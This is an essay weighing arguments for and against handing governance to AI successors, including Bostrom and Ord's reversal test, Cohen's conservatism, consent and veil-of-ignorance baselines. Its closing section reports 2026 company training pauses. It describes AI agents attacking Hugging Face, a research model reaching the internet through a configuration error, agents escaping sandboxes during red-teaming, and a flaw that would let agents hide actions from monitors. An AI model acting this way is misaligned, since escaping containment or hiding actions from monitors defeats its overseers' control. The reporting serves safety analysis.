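People obviously should not poison the water to avoid becoming cleverer. But Bostrom and Ord argue that if people are right to accept the higher intelligence in this case, they would also have strong reason to use the therapy even if there had never been any poison. In deciding not to poison the water, they have already taken into account whatever they would lose by becoming cleverer, including the difficulty and risk of adjusting.

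The story works because it makes two ideas of the status quo conflict. Accepting the therapy preserves the level of intelligence people had, while leaving the water alone preserves the course of events that will follow if they don't intervene. People confuse these two ideas when they call human control the default.

The right choice is less obvious in a similar story about AI. Suppose a solar storm disables much of the software that runs the power grid, and engineers must make thousands of decisions by hand. They install new AI systems to restore the old division of labour. When the original software comes back, they could keep both, which would leave AI with more authority than before the storm, or they could switch the new systems off, which would not be absurd. This test gives a reason to grant AI more authority only to someone who would keep the new systems. Even then, the reason supports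 more automation of power grids, which is a much smaller step than letting AI decide the long-term future.

### The cost of changing and the claims of the living

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes defend the status quo by pointing to the disruption a change would cause. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch. Replacing human government would be a far larger upheaval. Constitutions, courts and elections are all designed for human officeholders, and many people would resist a change, perhaps violently.

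The disruption caused by a transition is a good reason to go slowly but a weak reason to refuse forever. Bostrom and Ord point out that the disruption happens once, while the benefits of a better arrangement continue. Over a million years, even a very painful century would matter little if the new arrangement were much better. The objection also favors whoever is already in power. If AI systems had governed for two hundred years, it would count just as heavily against restoring human control. Enforcing a delay would also be very disruptive, because governments would need to build a worldwide inspectorate and close much of an industry.

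The claims of people now alive are a stronger reason for caution. Bostrom and Ord discuss a view on which we ought to benefit people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we decide, but have no general moral reason to create extra people just because their lives would be good. On this view, the happiness of AI successors who don't yet exist is no reason to build them. That would greatly weaken Shiller's case for replacing humanity, which depends on how much better the successors' lives would be.

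Bostrom and Ord reply that even this view leaves good reasons to raise intelligence. Almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to make yourself less clever by eating lead paint. People who think so should either accept that becoming a little cleverer would be good for them or explain why their present level is ideal. A very large change could turn someone into a different person, but children change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think growing up is bad for them. In these cases, though, the people who change also get the benefits, whereas under AI succession the benefits might all go to someone other than the people who gave up their place.

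But living people don't all want the same thing. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure could have a claim against precaution. Living people's claims also don't protect human rule for its own sake. If a kind AI government gave everyone now alive a longer and better life, it would meet most of their claims, apart from any claim to govern themselves. And if humans died out very gradually, as Shiller proposes, everyone now alive could live a full life first.

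### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of conservatism, which he describes as a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. He thinks it is a mistake to treat valuable things as mere containers for value, as if nothing were lost when something better replaced them.

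*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's statue of David. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to carve an Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. Cohen would keep the David. People who would destroy it care about beauty, but they don't properly value the existing statue, which has what Cohen calls particular value. Things can also have personal value because of their relation to someone. A woman may keep her wedding dress, even though she could buy a lovelier one, because it is the one she wore.

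Cohen applied both ideas to humanity. He said that we have a reason to preserve human beings as they are because they have a certain form of value, and an additional reason because "they are us". He would hesitate to let genetic engineers eliminate even a bad trait like envy, partly because it is part of what makes people the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues note that this view avoids a familiar problem for people who want to protect human nature, which is to explain why the results of a blind evolutionary process should be special. Cohen doesn't need them to be special, because on his view we would have had reason to preserve a different human nature if we had evolved one.

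Cohen's view is a serious reply to Shiller. Even if artificial creatures would live better lives than humans, Cohen would still have a reason not to replace us. His view also isn't status quo bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense, because he doesn't think the present is better than every alternative. He knows that his view has a downside and accepts it.

Cohen thinks, though, that a large enough improvement can outweigh the conservative bias, and that justice always does. Pugh and colleagues also doubt whether the bias covers future generations, since the humans who exist now are particular people, but "humanity" may not be a particular thing. They argue that survival could outweigh the preservation of human nature, so people should change the species if that were the only way to save it. Similarly, Cohen's conservatism would probably favour handing control to AI if that were the only way to keep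 humans alive.

Cohen also didn't object to every change. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it is, though not exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has installed plumbing and electricity over the centuries without losing its identity, while a glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle would threaten that identity. People could argue about whether an AI government would be more like the plumbing or the tower. Cohen's remarks are about human beings, who could stay much as they are under rulers who weren't human. Anyone defending human rule this way would have to show that human self-government is itself one of the valuable things that exist.

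Ball comes close to doing this. He bases humans' claim to stay in charge on their past rather than their intelligence, since he expects AI to become more intelligent than they are. Humans built civilisation from nothing, discovered morality and law, and made the art and the history, so he considers all of this their inheritance to look after. This is personal value on a very large scale. Ball concedes that AI systems are in some sense heirs too, because they have read nearly everything people have written down. Humans could also treasure their inheritance and still appoint someone else to manage it.

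In a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader (2013) raises a deeper difficulty for the view, which he takes Cohen to hold, that an existing thing has extra value on top of its ordinary value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an ordinary value of 100 and an extra 20 for existing, and that possible successors would have an ordinary value of 115. Since 115 is less than 120, people should keep humanity. But if someone replaces it anyway, the successors gain their own extra 20 for existing and are worth 135, so anyone who looks back should be glad of the change. It would then be wrong to replace the successors with humans. Bader suggests that it would be better to treat existing things as having a status that people must respect, rather than extra value to add to the total.

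*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) bases Cohen's view on psychology. People become attached to the things that make up part of their lives, and it hurts when someone severs those attachments. This account gives living people a real complaint if others abolish institutions they love, without assuming that everything has some mysterious extra value just because it exists. But the complaint depends on the attachment, and children who grew up under a good AI government might be just as attached to that government.

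### Self-determination

Dario Amodei gives a different kind of reason in the post that NDTV Profit printed. He says that advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since Greek and Roman times. He doubts that autocrats deliver them, but says that even if they did, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this applies equally to government by AI.

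If he is right, it doesn't matter how well AI systems would govern. Colonised peoples have often demanded independence without first proving that they would govern better than the colonial administrators. Ball makes the related point that a citizen doesn't lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement. The reversal tests can't show that this view is a bias, because Bostrom and Ord designed them for judgements about consequences and say that the tests can't fully deal with moral limits on how people may pursue good consequences.

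Self-determination also gives people who live under a dictator a reason to want change, so it isn't a defense of the status quo. It is therefore a more principled basis for refusing AI rule than loss aversion or habit, but it doesn't support human control in general. Amodei defends legitimate democratic control. A chief executive who ruled through obedient machines would violate self-determination as badly as a machine that ruled by itself.

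Because he includes security, the principle is very demanding. It would forbid a handover even if that were the only way to avoid extinction, and it would also forbid a global authority that suspended elections to stop dangerous AI research. Few people would accept such a strict rule in every case. Many democracies, for instance, limit some freedoms in wartime, although they are supposed to restore them afterwards. A more plausible version would allow temporary sacrifices for survival but not permanent ones.

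### Government as a service

Scott Alexander defends handover by comparing the state to a service provider. If government exists to help people achieve their own goals, he argues, they should judge it by its results, as they judge rubbish collection. He suspects that the wish for human rulers comes from a nationalist outlook, in which people feel good about having one of their own group at the top.

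In the mildest of Alexander's proposals, armies consist of AI systems that are loyal to democracy and to no individual. If AI soldiers obeyed the president instead, he could seize power whenever he liked, and if they obeyed several officials together, those officials could share power among themselves. Alexander concludes that it would be safer if the soldiers believed in democracy. He counts this as a kind of handover, though he thinks the main difference from our present reliance on human soldiers' beliefs is that it would be more final.

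In a bolder proposal, an honest and wise AI system runs for president against human politicians, and its policies are closer to the voter's own than any rival's. Alexander asks why anyone would vote against it. Another proposal gives each citizen an AI representative that studies her opinions, spends thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's representatives, and votes as she would if she had the time. She can overrule it whenever she wants.

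These examples show that AI systems could do a great deal of governing without violating self-determination. A representative whom the citizen can overrule is a delegate. An elected AI president could be one too, if voters could remove it at the next election and it had no power to stop them. If voters could never remove it, it would be a ruler, however well it governed. The comparison with rubbish collection would then fail, because people who are unhappy with a rubbish company can hire another one.

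Self-determination also has little to do with wanting a ruler who resembles oneself. People who freely elect a foreigner have it, unlike people governed without a vote by members of their own ethnic group. Alexander's argument about AI soldiers is stronger, because it shows that human control could by itself destroy self-determination. If only machines that refuse illegal orders can stop a president from becoming a dictator, someone who cares about self-determination has a reason to give those machines some authority.

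### What each reason protects

These reasons don't all protect the same thing, and someone who appeals to "humanity" may slide from one to another.

| Reason | Protects living people? | Protects the species? | Protects human rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition costs | Yes, from upheaval | No, if it dies out gradually | Only while change costs more than it gains |
| Claims of people now alive | Yes | Only so far as they want it to continue | Only so far as they want to govern themselves |
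| Cohen's particular value | Yes | Perhaps, if humanity counts as an existing thing | Only if self-government is itself a valuable thing to keep |
| Cohen's personal value | Yes, as people we cherish | Yes, for those who cherish it | Yes, for those who are attached to it |
| Self-determination | Yes, from rulers they can't remove | No, if everyone freely chooses to have no children | Yes, but only rule that is accountable to the people |

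An AI government that looked after everyone could satisfy most of the reasons for protecting living people and the species. The most direct reason for keeping humans in power is self-determination, which counts against permanent human tyranny as much as against AI rule. The harms of a transition, the claims of the living and Cohen's conservatism give human control some extra weight in a comparison with AI rule, but other considerations can outweigh them, so they don't justify exempting human control from the comparison. Someone could still argue that AI successors should bear a heavier burden of proof than human governments, as long as human governments with powerful AI also had to meet some burden. How heavy the burden on AI successors should be, and whether it could rest on something like consent without favouring humans simply for being human, depends on what the two sides could accept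 as a fair starting point.

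## Can a baseline be neutral between humans and AI successors?

A baseline is what we compare an option with to judge whether it causes harm or needs special justification. Suppose an aunt sends her nephew £50 every birthday and then stops. Compared with last year he has lost £50, but compared with a nephew who never had such an aunt he has lost nothing. People can agree about the facts and still disagree about whether she has harmed him. The dispute about AI succession is similar, because one side sees the end of human rule as a loss and the other sees its continuation as a missed chance.

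### Three uses of a baseline

We can use a baseline in three ways, and medicine has examples of each. A doctor might require a justification for treating a patient but not for leaving him alone. She might set a fixed level of health and refuse to do anything that could leave the patient below it. Or she might compare how the same patient, with the same illness, would do under each treatment. If his disease will kill him whatever she does, the fixed level rules out every option, including doing nothing. The comparison between treatments doesn't count his death against any of them, because none could have prevented it.

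A neutral baseline for AI succession should pass three tests:

1. It leaves at least one option permitted.
2. We can state it without naming humans or AIs.
3. Its verdict stays the same if someone redescribes the choice without changing it, for instance by splitting one possible outcome into two.

Someone could disguise a bias toward humans by writing "creatures with mothers" instead of "humans" in the baseline. We can detect this by reversing the roles. If AI systems had governed well for two hundred years and were deciding whether to hand power to humans, a neutral baseline should treat their choice as it treats ours.

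An exemption for whoever governs now mentions neither humans nor AIs and leaves an option permitted. But it would protect AI rulers from the day they took over, and what it permits depends on whether "leaving things alone" means preserving human rule or letting companies carry on. Using a fixed level of value as the baseline avoids these problems but can't distinguish between the options. In the invented table comparing accepting successors, enforced delay and a limited pause, all three had the same worst score, so any fixed level either rejects all of them or permits all of them.

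### Keeping options open

Perhaps both sides could agree to favour whatever keeps the most options open. Sunstein develops this idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), using an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. A government must decide whether to protect an ancient redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If it protects the forest now, it can still allow logging later, but nobody can restore the forest once it is gone. If the government doesn't yet know how much the forest is worth, it should therefore be willing to pay something to wait and find out. The most it should pay is the option value of waiting.

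The invented scores show how this could work for AI. Suppose human power is certain to stay accountable and there is an 80% chance that the successors are good. Accepting them today then has an expected value of 70 (80% of 100, minus 20% of 50), compared with 60 for refusing forever. Now suppose a few years of testing would reveal for certain whether the successors are good, but would lower the final score by 5 points. Humans would then hand over power and score 95 if the successors are good, or keep control and score 55 if they are bad. Waiting has an expected value of 87, so humans should wait, even though they should accept the successors today if no test is available.

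This advantage depends on being able to act on the results. Delay usually leaves a later handover possible, but not if the enforcers refuse to disband or a regime permanently fixes its values. If such an outcome scores −50, waiting is better than accepting successors today only if the probability of that outcome is below about 12%.

Delay can also make a handover more dangerous without ruling it out. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap forward when the pause ends, which he thinks would be riskier than steady progress. An exemption for national security could move the work from civilian companies to the military, where there would be less openness and democratic oversight. And if the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, governments may no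 longer be able to refuse succession either.

A civilisation can also wait longer than a person can. *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* argues for patience with molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people can have it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, but if it goes wrong, the damage might last indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to AI if we consider the species as a whole. But many people now alive would die during a long delay, and for them the delay would be as final as a handover. Sunstein accepts that both options in a choice can involve irreversible losses.

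A preference for reversible options does treat humans and AIs alike. AI rulers who followed it would be slow to hand power to humans if they thought humans would never give it back. As a strict rule, though, it would reject anything that might close off the other options forever, and delay might do that, so the paralysis returns. As one consideration among several, it gives useful advice, but only to people who can estimate probabilities such as the 12% above. The advice also depends on how they divide up time. If they choose a one-year delay thirty times, each delay looks easy to reverse, but a single thirty-year delay may not, even if the same inspectors do the same work throughout.

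### Asking for consent

Consent is attractive as a baseline because it doesn't require people to agree about which future is best. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) begins with an argument from the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur. Someone who plays Russian roulette with her own head may have decided the risk is worth it. If she plays it with somebody else's head without his consent, she acts wrongly, however small the chance of killing him and however much anyone would gain. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar think that doing this to him without his consent would be wrong even with a toy gun that squirts water.

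A government that followed this rule strictly could hardly do anything. Cars kill people who never agreed to the danger, and governments allow them because completely safe traffic would be extremely expensive. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar therefore treat precaution as a political principle, under which a community balances the duty not to impose risks without consent against its other aims. They suggest that communities debate and adopt a standard form of argument, and offer one with five premises:

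1. The technology or practice has some beneficial purpose and can achieve it.
2. It is scientifically plausible that it would cause a certain harm.
3. The harm is significant.
4. There is no morally acceptable scenario in which the potential victims, properly informed, would consent to the risk.
5. The benefit would not compensate for the harm.

If all five hold, the community should use an alternative that imposes no risk without consent. If there isn't one, it should take measures that avoid or reduce the harm. If no such measures exist, it should ban the practice until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban.

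None of this mentions humans or AIs, and it might well justify a ban on handover. Could it also justify a ban on enforcing that ban? Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar think their first premise makes it hard to object to precautionary measures on precautionary grounds. Someone who attacks climate policy this way, for example, must first admit that the policy would reduce the damage from climate change, which deniers don't want to do. This is a good reply to deniers, but people who fear a worldwide inspectorate can readily admit that it would prevent an AI takeover, because their fear is that it would then become permanent.

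The argument therefore rests mainly on the fourth premise. Whether people would consent to a risk depends on what would happen to them otherwise. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and proposes risky surgery instead. A healthy person would refuse a 10% chance of death in return for nothing, while a patient whose heart is failing might gladly accept the same chance in surgery. Both comparisons could describe the same launch of an AI system, but they differ over whether humanity is healthy or dying without it. We need a baseline before we can ask whether people would consent, so we can't use consent to choose the baseline.

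The surgeon also needs only one person's agreement. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that, at 58, he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and that he finds it abhorrent to argue for speeding up in present circumstances. Someone who expects to die of cancer next year might feel the same way about slowing down. If everyone alive can veto risks to their own life, these two people can together block both choices.

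A vote would avoid the deadlock, but someone must decide who votes. The obvious answer is everyone who exists, which means humans, unless some present AI systems count too. Humans would then stay in charge until they agreed to stop, and minds not yet created could not object to being ruled by humans or to never being created. This restores the human default without mentioning humans. If AIs ruled instead, the same rule would let them veto a return to human government, so it favours whoever is already in charge.

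Bostrom's calculations also count only existing people, but he doesn't claim that nobody else matters. A reply to a critic in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes this focus as one possible part of a more plausible view. A comment in another thread on the paper says that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia. This is true, but governments also tend to neglect foreigners, and few people would call that fair.

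Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar think we can include future people by asking what they would consent to. Their fourth premise is satisfied if we find it unthinkable that the victims would accept the harm, even if they turn out not to mind it, so we don't need to know anyone's actual preferences. This is a reasonable way to protect our grandchildren, who will probably be a lot like us, but it's less reasonable for artificial minds. Humans might find it unthinkable that anyone would agree to live without a body, or to be switched off every evening, while a digital mind might see nothing wrong with either.

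A deeper problem, also raised in Shiller's case for replacing humanity, is that our policies affect who will be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *The Further Future* that the later victims of a risky policy would never have existed under a safe one, so if their lives are well worth living, the policy wasn't worse for them. It may even have benefited them, if bringing someone into existence can be a benefit. The same goes for most people who might live under a tyranny of enforcers, and for most minds that successors might mistreat. If they are glad to be alive, they can't complain that another policy would have been better for them, although most of us would still think the chosen policy was bad.

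### Choosing without knowing who you will be

As part of their scheme, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar ask whether people would accept a risk if they didn't know who would suffer the harm. Several economists and philosophers have built theories of justice on this idea. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, describes an early version by the economist William Vickrey, who imagined an immigrant with an equal chance of taking any person's place in a new society. The philosopher John Rawls called a similar device the veil of ignorance. If we don't know whether we will be humans or machines, we have no selfish reason to favour either.

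The veil doesn't settle how cautious we should be, however. As *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* explains, people who assign themselves an equal chance of being anyone will maximise their expected well-being by choosing the society with the highest average. Rawls denied that they would know these probabilities, and thought they would choose a principle that gives priority to the worst off. If successors lived splendidly and kept a few humans in misery, average well-being could be high, but someone who followed Rawls would worry about being one of the humans.

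Averages also lead to odd results when population size can vary. *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* compares a world of a million people, each with a well-being of 10, with a world of 100 people at 11. If you will certainly be somebody in whichever world you pick, you should pick the smaller one, even if it contains only one person, provided she doesn't mind being alone. By this standard, a single blissful machine would be a better successor to humanity than a galaxy full of people who were nearly as happy.

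Parfit thought that this misuses the veil. According to the handout *Derek Parfit's objections to John Rawls*, he objected that the method assumes we exist in every outcome. That assumption is harmless when we choose a tax system, but not when we choose how many people there will be, since most people in the larger population wouldn't exist in the smaller one. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) defends the average and says the veil can't work if we must also consider the infinite number of possible people who will never exist.

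Hammond includes possible people, but only finitely many. He takes a group large enough to contain everyone who might exist under any option, and treats never existing as a possible outcome for each of them, with a utility of zero. Everyone behind the veil then has the same chance of being any member of the group, including those who never exist. The group is the same size whatever we choose, so the option with the highest average utility across the group also has the highest total.

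To see how much this matters, suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans could either keep control, leaving 10 billion humans with a well-being of 10 each, or give way to 1,000 billion digital minds with a well-being of 6 each. The table gives the expected well-being of someone behind the veil.

| Who might you turn out to be? | Humans keep control | Digital minds succeed them | Better option |
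|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who exists under that option | 10 | 6 | Humans keep control |
| Anyone who could exist, with non-existence worth 0 | 0.1 | 5.9 | Digital minds succeed them |
| Anyone who could exist, with non-existence worth 7 | 7.0 | 6.0 | Humans keep control |

Hammond notes that the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson propose something like valuing non-existence at 7. They set a critical level that a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better, to avoid the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and much happier one. Hammond prefers a level of zero. The choice of level has nothing to do with whether anyone favours humans, but in this example it determines who inherits the future.

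We also have to decide which possible minds belong to the group. Rawls imagined that the people behind the veil all belong to the same generation without knowing which one. Forster, in a thesis on Rawls, objects that this allows bias based on date of birth. AI successors would be especially likely to suffer from that bias, since nearly all of them would come later. But if we drop Rawls's restriction, we have to count minds that exist only because of our choice, and some are hard to count. If a computer runs a thousand identical copies of one digital mind, we could describe them as a thousand people or as one person a thousand times over, and the average and total may depend on which description we use. If the machines feel nothing, it isn't clear that anyone could turn out to be one of them.

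Even with an agreed list, we would have to measure human and artificial well-being on the same scale. Hammond's main topic is a version of this problem among humans. He imagines choosing, behind the veil, whether a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic should go to a cricket match or a baseball game together. Knowing exactly how strongly each feels about sport compared with other things in life isn't enough to compare the value of a good day for one with that of a good day for the other. Hammond points out that if we shrink everybody else's scale enough, one person's preferences will decide everything.

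His remedy is to have people choose between different probabilities of becoming each person. If someone would otherwise not exist, and is indifferent between a 10% chance of one life and a 30% chance of another, she values the first life three times as highly. These choices are already hard with the sports fans, and nobody has much idea how to make them about life as a vast AI system that manages a thousand factories at once.

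If the welfare of humans and AIs can be measured on one scale, one way to be neutral between them is to ignore who is who. *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size* discusses an approach of this kind, on which an option is unjust if we can rearrange who gets what under some alternative so that the alternative becomes better for someone and worse for nobody. For example, if equal numbers of humans and AIs will exist whatever happens, human rule might give each human 8 and each AI 2, while AI rule would give each AI 9 and each human 2. Swapping the two groups' shares under AI rule would give each human 9 and each AI 2, which is better for the humans than human rule and no worse for the AIs, so human rule is unjust on this approach. Many people would object that humans should not give up so much to make somebody else happier. They may be right, but accepting their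 objection means rejecting a baseline that is neutral in this sense.

In practice, the AIs might exist only if humans decide to build them. For such cases, the paper develops its approach by counting an option as just when, and only when, it wrongs no one. It is hard to see how humans could wrong a mind by never creating it, so this version probably privileges existing people again.

### Comparing options in the same state of the world

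We can avoid asking who deserves to inherit the future by comparing what each option would lead to. The following rule is an illustration, not a published result, and uses the same invented table. It permits an option only if, in every state of the world (each column of the table), that option scores no more than 100 points below the best alternative.

The table below lists how far each option falls short of the best alternative in each state. An option fails if any of its shortfalls is over 100.

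| Option | Good successors, accountable humans | Good successors, tyrannical humans | Bad successors, accountable humans | Bad successors, tyrannical humans | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept successors | 0 | 0 | 110 | 0 | No |
| Enforced delay | 40 | 150 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Limited pause | 10 | 80 | 20 | 0 | Yes |

Only the pause passes the new rule. The strong precautionary principle rejected the pause because it scores −50 if both the successors and the humans turn out badly. The new rule doesn't count that outcome against the pause, because every option scores −50 in that state.

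This is still a precautionary rule, because it rejects an option for what it might do, however unlikely. It uses the same shortfalls as minimax regret, but minimax regret always picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, while a rule with a fixed limit may reject every option. Suppose the authority behind the pause is harder to remove than we thought, so that the pause scores −10 instead of 20 when the successors are good and the humans tyrannical. Its shortfall then rises to 110, and the rule leads to paralysis again because no option passes.

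The rule does well on neutrality because it uses only scores, so AI rulers who faced the same possible outcomes would get the same answer. It is also less sensitive to redescription than leximin, whose result changed when we split one state into two with identical scores. That split doesn't affect this rule, which depends only on the largest shortfall.

But merging states can change the verdict. Suppose we describe only whether the successors are good, and give each option its average score, assuming humans are equally likely to be accountable or tyrannical. With good successors, acceptance scores 100, delay 5 and the pause 55. With bad successors, they score −50, 5 and −5. The largest shortfall is now 95, so the rule permits all three options. The averages hide the cases where human tyranny makes delay disastrous. To use the rule properly, we have to separate states when an option's score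 would differ greatly between them.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The rule assumes that we can put every outcome on one scale. The table scores bad successors and human tyrants equally at −50, though some successors might kill everyone and some tyrants might do less harm. If extinction caused by successors scored −200, acceptance would score 150 lower than delay even in the state where the humans became tyrants, and we could no longer ignore that state.

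People can also bring back the human default through the scores. Suppose someone takes 50 points off every future that AI successors govern because humans aren't in charge. Acceptance then scores 50 if the successors are good. Delay's largest shortfall drops from 150 to exactly 100, so the rule now permits delay as well as the pause. The deduction may be reasonable if, for instance, someone shares Cohen's attachment to existing things or thinks self-government matters for its own sake. But it needs an argument, and a successionist could just as easily deduct points from futures that humans govern.

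The limit of 100 is also arbitrary. With the original scores, a limit below 80 forbids all three options. A limit from 80 up to 110 permits only the pause, a limit from 110 up to 150 also permits acceptance, and a limit of 150 or more permits all three. The effect of the limit also depends on the scale. If we doubled every score and kept the limit at 100, the rule would forbid even the pause. We could instead express the limit as two-thirds of the distance between the best and worst scores in the table, but we would then have to explain why two-thirds is the right amount of risk.

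We should set the limit before we see the options' scores, for much the same reason that a researcher should decide what counts as a positive result before running the experiment. If we lowered the limit until only one option passed, or raised it until one did, we would always get an answer, but the limit would have no purpose, because we would choose the same option as under minimax regret. Someone who believes that certain risks are unacceptable should be prepared to find that every available option carries one.

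Large benefits cause a different problem. Suppose good successors would create so much happiness that accepting them scores 10,000. Delay and the pause would then fall thousands of points short if the successors are good, and acceptance would still fall 110 short if they are bad. Every option would fail, and the pause would fail only because it led to a pleasant future instead of a far better one. Most people don't think of precaution as a duty to avoid missing out on benefits like these.

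We could fix this by combining the comparison with a fixed level of value, so that a shortfall counts only if it leaves the option with a score below zero. The pause passes again, even if good successors are worth 10,000, because it never falls below zero except where every option does equally badly. Acceptance and delay still fail, since each can lead to a score of −50 that another option would have avoided. But now the two sides have to agree on what zero means. It might be a future no better than an empty universe, for example, and they could easily disagree about whether a galaxy of busy but unconscious machines is better than that.

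Finally, the result depends on which options we list. If nobody had thought of the pause, acceptance and delay would both have failed. Adding an option can also cause trouble. Suppose someone proposes a perfect scheme that scores 100 whatever the successors and the humans are like. If both turned out badly, the pause, acceptance and delay would each fall 150 short of it, so the rule would forbid everything except the scheme. That would be correct if the scheme were feasible, but otherwise we would have rejected every real option because of one that nobody could carry out. We should therefore list only options that people could choose. The pause has to meet this condition too, and its scores rest on generous assumptions about how people would use it.

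## Is there a workable option between handing over and refusing?

A rule that compares options is useful only if at least one real option is reasonably good. In the invented table, the limited pause did best because it was scored on the assumption that people would use the time well and that the authority behind the pause would expire. Another candidate is revocable delegation, in which AI systems do much of the work of governing but humans can dismiss them. AI companies tried small, voluntary pauses in 2026. Nobody has yet let AI systems govern a country, so the case for revocable delegation still depends on thought experiments.

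### Amodei's plan for pacing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow down how quickly they make AI more capable. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of its next generation and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

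His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also backed the plan, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested companies could hold new abilities back from the public.

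Amodei argues for pacing, in which companies keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that matter. Today's models do show those faults, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists testing, alignment and interpretability (looking inside a model to find out how it works) among the things he would spend the time on.

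In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He now wants a legal speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

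### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The 2026 pauses affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers reward it for doing tasks well.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically good at hacking | Over |
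| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei | Still in force |

The first pause was narrow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products also continued. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let this work resume one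 workload at a time. Under its new monitoring rules, staff should halt an activity if they get a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI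 told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic moved staff to security work during its delay and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model to improve its successors.

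Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car, not just slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI can fully improve itself, it will need six more generations to reach the level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain only 12 weeks.

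The critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody outside can check that the company changed it. The essay accepts that something changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides when the delay ends and which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. METR's new access to the company could partly address this if METR can see the schedules and publish what it finds.

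### From company pauses to an international one

The company pauses are some evidence that a short delay can be useful. OpenAI's agents found ways to escape that the company hadn't known about, and it closed them before resuming training. OpenAI's pauses also ended, but a company loses money while its training is on hold, which gives it a reason to resume that an international inspectorate would not have.

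No rival had to stop either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Under the draft treaty against superintelligence, governments would have to stop companies that wanted to continue, including companies in countries that never signed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to overcome such resistance, so we can learn almost nothing from their experience about whether enforcement would work or whether the enforcers would give up their powers.

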